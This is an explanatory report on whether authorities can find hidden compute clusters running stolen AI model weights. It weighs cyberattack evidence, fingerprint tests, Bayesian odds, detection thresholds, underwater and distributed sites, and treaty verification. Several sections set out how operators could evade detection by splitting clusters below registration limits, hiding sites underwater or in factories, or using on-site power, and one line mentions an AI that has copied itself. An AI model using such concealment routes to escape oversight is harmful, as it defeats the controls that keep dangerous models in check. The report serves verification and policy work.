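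The accusation also has weak points. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but give no direct evidence that it directed them. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Distillation is common in legitimate research, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, so one model's resemblance to another is not by itself evidence of wrongdoing.

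### When cyberattacks suddenly increase

Investigators might instead detect a hidden model by its effects. If someone stole a model that was very good at hacking, attacks might become more frequent or more skillful. Attacks seemed to follow this pattern in the fall of 2026. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers were issuing security patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

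The NCSC has a simpler explanation than stolen weights for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that attackers were using software built for testing a company's defenses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited only known weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the programs worked faster and more persistently than people but gave attackers no fundamentally new ability. The programs also produced a lot of noticeable activity, which a thief trying to keep a model secret would probably avoid.

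Other evidence supports this explanation. Johnson reports that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said at a hacker conference in November that attackers get good results even from older open models such as DeepSeek's. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, a hacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which the open model Kimi K2.5 was competitive with the leading closed models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses.

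More skillful attacks would be a better sign than more frequent ones, but they are becoming more likely with or without a theft. In December 2026 the NCSC followed its warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which links the danger to the steady progress of frontier models. A government that suddenly becomes better at hacking may have trained a better model of its own, bought access to one or hired good people. A company that suddenly catches up in AI research could likewise have distilled a rival's model or found a better training method.

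Individual attacks can provide more specific evidence. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that many early AI-assisted attackers made basic mistakes, such as leaving prompts in their malware or leaving servers exposed to the internet. An exposed server might lead investigators to the model, or show that the attacker was only renting access to a commercial one. Malware also once helped investigators identify attackers because groups reused their tools, but analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each target.

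If a hidden model is running an attacking agent, defenders might be able to question the model through that agent. The agent reads files and web pages on the machines it enters, so defenders could leave fingerprint questions on a decoy computer and watch how it responds. This would be much less reliable than questioning a chatbot, because the agent may ignore the questions and its operator may notice them.

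### How much a clue should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should raise a suspicion:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a hidden copy, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. Suppose investigators think there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain hacking group is running a stolen model. They then see an unusually sophisticated attack, which is ten times as likely if the group has the model. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. This evidence is strong by most standards, but it is still about ten times as likely that the group isn't running the model as that it is.

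The table starts from the same 1% suspicion. In the first row, the assumed probability of a rise in attacks is 90% if the group has a stolen model and 60% even if it does not, because open models are improving anyway.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| General rise in attacks | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Tenfold clue | 10 | 9% |
| Positive Stemma test | 88 | 47% |
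| Tenfold clue and positive Stemma test | 880 | 90% |

The ratio of 88 is Stemma's 87.8% detection rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate. It compares a related model with an unrelated one, so it would be lower if the suspect might instead have distilled the original or might be reselling access to it. The last row also assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent. A second news report about the same wave of attacks would add almost no evidence, because both reports would exist whether or not anyone had stolen a model.

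These calculations are most useful for deciding what to do next. At 9%, it would make sense to check the group's purchases or try to get a sample of its model's text. A raid would be much harder to justify, and a public accusation against another government would be harder still.

### A copy that only its owner sees

Many likely uses of a stolen model produce no public text. A surveillance agency could use the model to sort intercepted messages and share the model's reports only with its own staff. A state could use it for AI research and release only a better model months later, and that model might share few of the original's habits. A group that uses it for hacking may leave only short commands and code.

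The detection rates in the fingerprint tests apply only after an investigator has something to test:

overall chance of detection = chance of getting a usable sample × chance that the test recognizes it

Investigators have nothing to test if the operator keeps everything the model writes inside the building. If they had a 5% chance of getting enough text from a private cluster, a test that recognized 92.5% of samples would detect the model less than 5% of the time. Finding no match would lower a 1% suspicion only to about 0.95%. An informant or an intercepted message could provide the missing sample, but by then investigators would already have a lead to the cluster.

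## At what cluster size does detection fail?

Searches from outside become much less reliable for sites smaller than around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searchers to find most undisguised sites of at least that size, but far fewer of the smaller ones. A thief's site can be well below that threshold, because a stolen model can run on eight chips.

The table combines figures from earlier sections. The figures for conversations are for K2.6 running on H200s in separate servers, and those for training are for H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The last column applies only if nobody has disguised the site.

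| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a thief could do with stolen weights | Outside methods that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | Run 16 conversations, or remove safeguards in about an hour | Tips, purchase records and traces of the theft; electricity records only in a place like a house or empty shop |
| 100 | 100 kW | Run 200 conversations, or do 10^23 FLOP of further training in a month | The same |
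| 1,000 | 1 MW | Run 2,000 conversations, or do 10^23 FLOP in three days | Informants and purchase records; images and electricity records mainly to check a suspect |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Run 20,000 conversations, or do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in two months | Satellite images to find candidates, and all other methods to check them |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Run 200,000 conversations, or train a new model with 10^26 FLOP in a month | All methods |

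The 10-megawatt limit applies to searching a whole country from a distance. Police in Malaysia and Iran have found thousands of cryptocurrency mines that drew between 30 and 150 kilowatts, but often because of stolen electricity or a tip.

Newer chips help the thief because they can run more conversations on the same power. One rack of 72 GB300s runs about as many conversations as 1,000 H200s, but draws little more power than the 100-chip cluster in the table.

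### How firm is the limit?

The limit rests largely on Clymer's small classifier test, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might find smaller sites.

Even large sites might escape detection if their operators deliberately conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also say that researchers have not studied active concealment enough, so this range is a judgment and could be wrong in either direction.

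Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only what is technically feasible. In practice, a search could miss sites much larger than 10,000 chips if a court refuses to release electricity records or a state turns inspectors away. They also leave open what governments would do after finding a site.

They write that a treaty would monitor only the chips that owners choose to show if nobody can find hidden sites. They still don't recommend concentrating research on detection, because tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones may be easier to improve.

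The detection limit is better measured in megawatts than in chips, because satellites and utilities detect cooling and power use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' computation per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site built five years from now would have about ten times the computing power of one built today and be no easier to detect. A 10-megawatt site using GB300s can already support about 140,000 simultaneous conversations with K2.6.

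### Ten clusters among a million buildings

Suppose a country has a million buildings with similar cooling and power use, and ten of them contain a hidden cluster. Suppose investigators also have a test that catches 99% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent buildings. No published test is nearly this accurate for small clusters.

true hits = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

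A flagged building has only about a 1% chance of containing a cluster. The test rarely makes a mistake, but most flags are still false because buildings without clusters outnumber those with them by 100,000 to one.

Someone would then have to visit about 1,010 buildings. As a precedent for AI inspections, Rahman cites a treaty that took effect in 2011 and let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. At that rate, the visits would take 56 years. Police working in their own country could go much faster. Malaysian police raided suspected cryptocurrency mines about 58 times a month, and at that pace they would finish in a year and a half, but 1,000 of the raids would be on innocent owners.

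The figure of ten hidden clusters is also only an assumption, and if the true number is zero, every alarm is false. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. Thefts may have gone unnoticed or unreported, so nobody outside the intelligence services can say how many clusters a search should expect to find.

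A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it wrongly flags different buildings from the first. The table shows the results when investigators apply a second test to the flagged buildings and keep only those it also flags. In each case, the second test catches 99% of the clusters that the first test caught.

| Second test | Clusters kept | Innocent buildings kept | Chance that a remaining building has a cluster |
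|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of the first test's false alarms | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Wrongly flags 10% of them | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags half of them | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

The second row requires the two tests to be independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent. The data come from separate sources, but the false alarms probably overlap. For example, a cold-storage warehouse could set off both tests because it needs large cooling equipment, and running that equipment day and night creates a high, steady electricity load.

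Delivery records for AI servers would be a better second test, since a cold-storage company has no reason to buy them. This test would still flag lawful AI companies, so investigators would need another way to tell them from thieves.

Combining two methods helps less when both miss the same clusters. If each method misses half of all clusters, together they miss a quarter if their failures are independent, but still half in the worst case, where both miss the same ones. Moving a cluster underground, for example, hides it from both ordinary and thermal cameras. A state that runs a hidden site may also control the utility, the customs office and the police, and could falsify all their records.

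Investigators also have to decide whether to act on one alarm or wait for two. If two independent tests each catch half of the clusters, investigators who act on either alarm will find 75% of them, while those who wait for both will find 25% but have fewer false leads.

### Under the sea, underground or in a factory

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan Island.

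The study finds that submarine cables could supply the 150 to 200 megawatts needed and that seawater could cool the chips. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians can often fix such faults by reseating or cleaning a part by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. A state would need to either do very difficult maintenance underwater or have a lot of spare equipment.

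Once such a site was running, it could be hard to find. In most coastal waters, the heat would spread out before it warmed the surface measurably. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers of the site, usually inside the suspected country's waters. The hum of the site's transformers would also resemble that of a wind farm or a ship's generator.

Construction would be easier to notice. According to the study, about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls. Analysts can follow the ships by satellite and watch the shipyards.

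The study concludes that an underwater site is possible for a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost, but a relatively unlikely way to cheat. Equipment is easier to repair in mines and ordinary industrial buildings, and an industrial building can also receive deliveries and staff without attracting attention. Sites on land may be easier to detect once they are running, but building them attracts less notice.

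Timing therefore matters as much as location, because satellites can't record construction that finished before the search began. A cluster in an existing factory may need no visible construction. Generating power on site would keep its electricity use out of the utility's records, though the generator and its fuel supply could attract attention.

The repair problem is also much smaller for someone who only wants to run a stolen model. Meta's figures imply one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have a fault every half hour, 1,000 chips every two days, and eight chips about every nine months. If each server runs its own copy of the model, a fault stops only that server. A small hidden site would need few repair visits wherever it was, so neighbors and potential informants would have less to notice.

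### Many small sites instead of one

An operator could also split a large cluster among many small sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues originally required owners to register clusters based only on computing power. Some chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so an unregistered site could have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s.

Rahman simulated how a developer could train a model across such sites using ordinary internet connections. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. These figures are uncertain, especially for the larger run, because the largest real training run of this kind used less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

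In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit, which would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. The post estimates that a cheating developer would then need five times as many sites and nearly twice the money. Rahman's full paper, published a month later, gives the same increase in sites but puts the extra cost at about 50%.

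MIRI expects the extra sites to expose the operation. It assumes tens of thousands of them, each needing visits from technicians who might talk. Most of Rahman's examples would need far fewer sites. Even with five times as many sites, the 10^25 FLOP run would use about 170, which a much smaller and more carefully chosen team could maintain.

The memory limit has a different effect on stolen weights. K3 no longer fits in any unregistered cluster, though it could have fit in some under the old rule. But K2.6 still fits, and K3 would too if someone compressed its weights to about 3 bits each, which might reduce its accuracy. MIRI designed the limit to obstruct training, which takes far more memory per weight than running a finished model.

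Running a stolen model at many sites is also simpler than training across them, because the copies don't have to exchange updates and so there is no regular traffic between sites to notice. The operator's main problem is that every site is another chance to be caught. If each site has an independent 2% chance of being discovered in a year, the chance that at least one is discovered that year is 18% for ten sites and 87% for 100.

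Finding and shutting down one of 100 identical servers removes only 1% of the operation's computing power. MIRI hopes inspectors could find evidence at one site that leads to the rest. Rahman warns that some newer training methods can continue after losing several sites, and recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once. Copies of a model used only for inference don't depend on one another, so investigators would have to connect them through a common buyer, supplier or technician.

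### Why a search might still succeed

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they don't rely only on cameras and meters. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if governments implemented it fully.

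Taps and sensors are of little use at a site that nobody has found, but the three layers that depend on people could still work there. Baker and colleagues expect those layers to remain useful even if an operator spreads its work over small clusters, because spreading it out takes more accomplices. Governments could also start using these layers with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues studied violations that use thousands of chips, and a few people running one server would be much harder to detect.

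Inspectors don't have to find every cluster to discourage people from running one. A rational operator would be deterred if

chance of discovery × penalty > gain from cheating

If the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter a violation. A company could lose its business and its managers could go to prison, so even a modest chance of discovery might deter them. States could face sanctions or, in the most extreme proposals, military strikes on their data centers. The argument is weaker for a criminal group that already risks long prison sentences, and may not apply at all to an AI system that has copied itself.

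Political will could also change what searchers can do. Governments are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks they might if they believed an AI race would end in catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Barnett also expects that leaders worried enough to restrict their own AI companies would be willing to enforce the rules on others.

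The nuclear record partly supports this view. According to Baker, the strongest verification systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation, although there were only a few. All of these systems grew out of weaker ones. American and Soviet inspectors, for example, checked intermediate-range missiles before their governments let them check long-range ones. Baker concludes that governments should build a limited AI inspection system early, with legal powers that they can expand quickly in a crisis.

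### Why it might come too late

Barnett's main warning applies directly to stolen weights. A model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. While no catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on the large sites needed to create one. Once one exists, they would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, including small ones, which Barnett considers much harder and perhaps prohibitively difficult.

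Barnett thinks that if a dangerous model's weights leaked, it is very likely that the model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and that preventing people from using it could become effectively impossible. The memory figures for K2.6 and K3 support the claim that it could run on such a cluster. Whether its use could be prevented depends on who has the weights. Authorities might contain a leak to one small group, but they would struggle to show that nobody had made another copy.

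Even if police seize a cluster, its owner might be able to start another from a backup of the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies, because developers spread a model over many chips and regularly save its progress. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

The amount of hardware needed also keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a training job that needs 1,000 chips this year would need about 37 in three years. At the highest, it would need about 17 next year. Either reduction would turn a cluster that a utility might notice into one that looks like an ordinary customer.

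Nobody knows at what point control would become impossible, so Barnett recommends tracking chips and slowing their spread before governments are sure they need to. Barnett also argues that not training dangerous models would cost far less than containing them afterward, and would rule out their theft.

The optimists and Barnett disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different situations. The hopeful arguments mostly concern thousands of chips, many accomplices, or a time before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett's warning concerns a finished model and a handful of chips, which is the situation after a theft. A theft might be less serious if open models catch up within months, since the hidden copy would then give its owner little that others lack. But by then everyone would have access to the same dangerous abilities.

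### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the limits of detection in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted seven.

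Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The debate was also about how easily a country could hide a test by decoupling, which means muffling an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a complete ban assumed conditions that made decoupling easy, and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was too much. Supporters emphasized how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Both sides made technical claims, but how much risk of cheating to accept was not only a scientific question.

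A similar dispute began in February 2026, when an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and using decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless, as Liang reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026).

The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, said its instruments had recorded two seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

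CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* used a second method, satellite imagery, and found nothing that supported or disproved the claim. The test ban treaty provides for further checks that could address such a dispute, but they will not be available until nine more countries ratify the treaty and it enters into force.

Whether a 500-tonne detection limit is good enough depends on what a country could learn from a smaller nuclear test. Liang cites a 2012 report by the National Academies of Sciences, which found that tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a country improve its weapon designs. A country could therefore improve its designs with a test at about a fifth of the detection limit, and even smaller tests could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons.

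The gap is much wider for stolen AI models. Eight chips are enough to do harm, but searches from outside can only find clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, over 1,000 times as many. Governments could accept that gap and search only for large sites, as Baker and colleagues propose, or they could try to close it by registering small clusters and inspecting ordinary businesses, which would cost much more and intrude much more on privacy.

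Asking for more certainty can also make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a cycle in which a country limits what inspectors may see because it fears they will spy on it. These limits leave more doubt about whether the country is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Daley suggests designing monitoring systems that reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and having both sides test them before negotiating positions become fixed.

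Daley's example is an agreement on large training runs, where discovering a run early leaves time to respond. He writes that inspectors who find a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model provide information but no warning. When weights are stolen, the model has been finished and copied before the search begins, so governments would be deciding how much hidden use of it they could tolerate.
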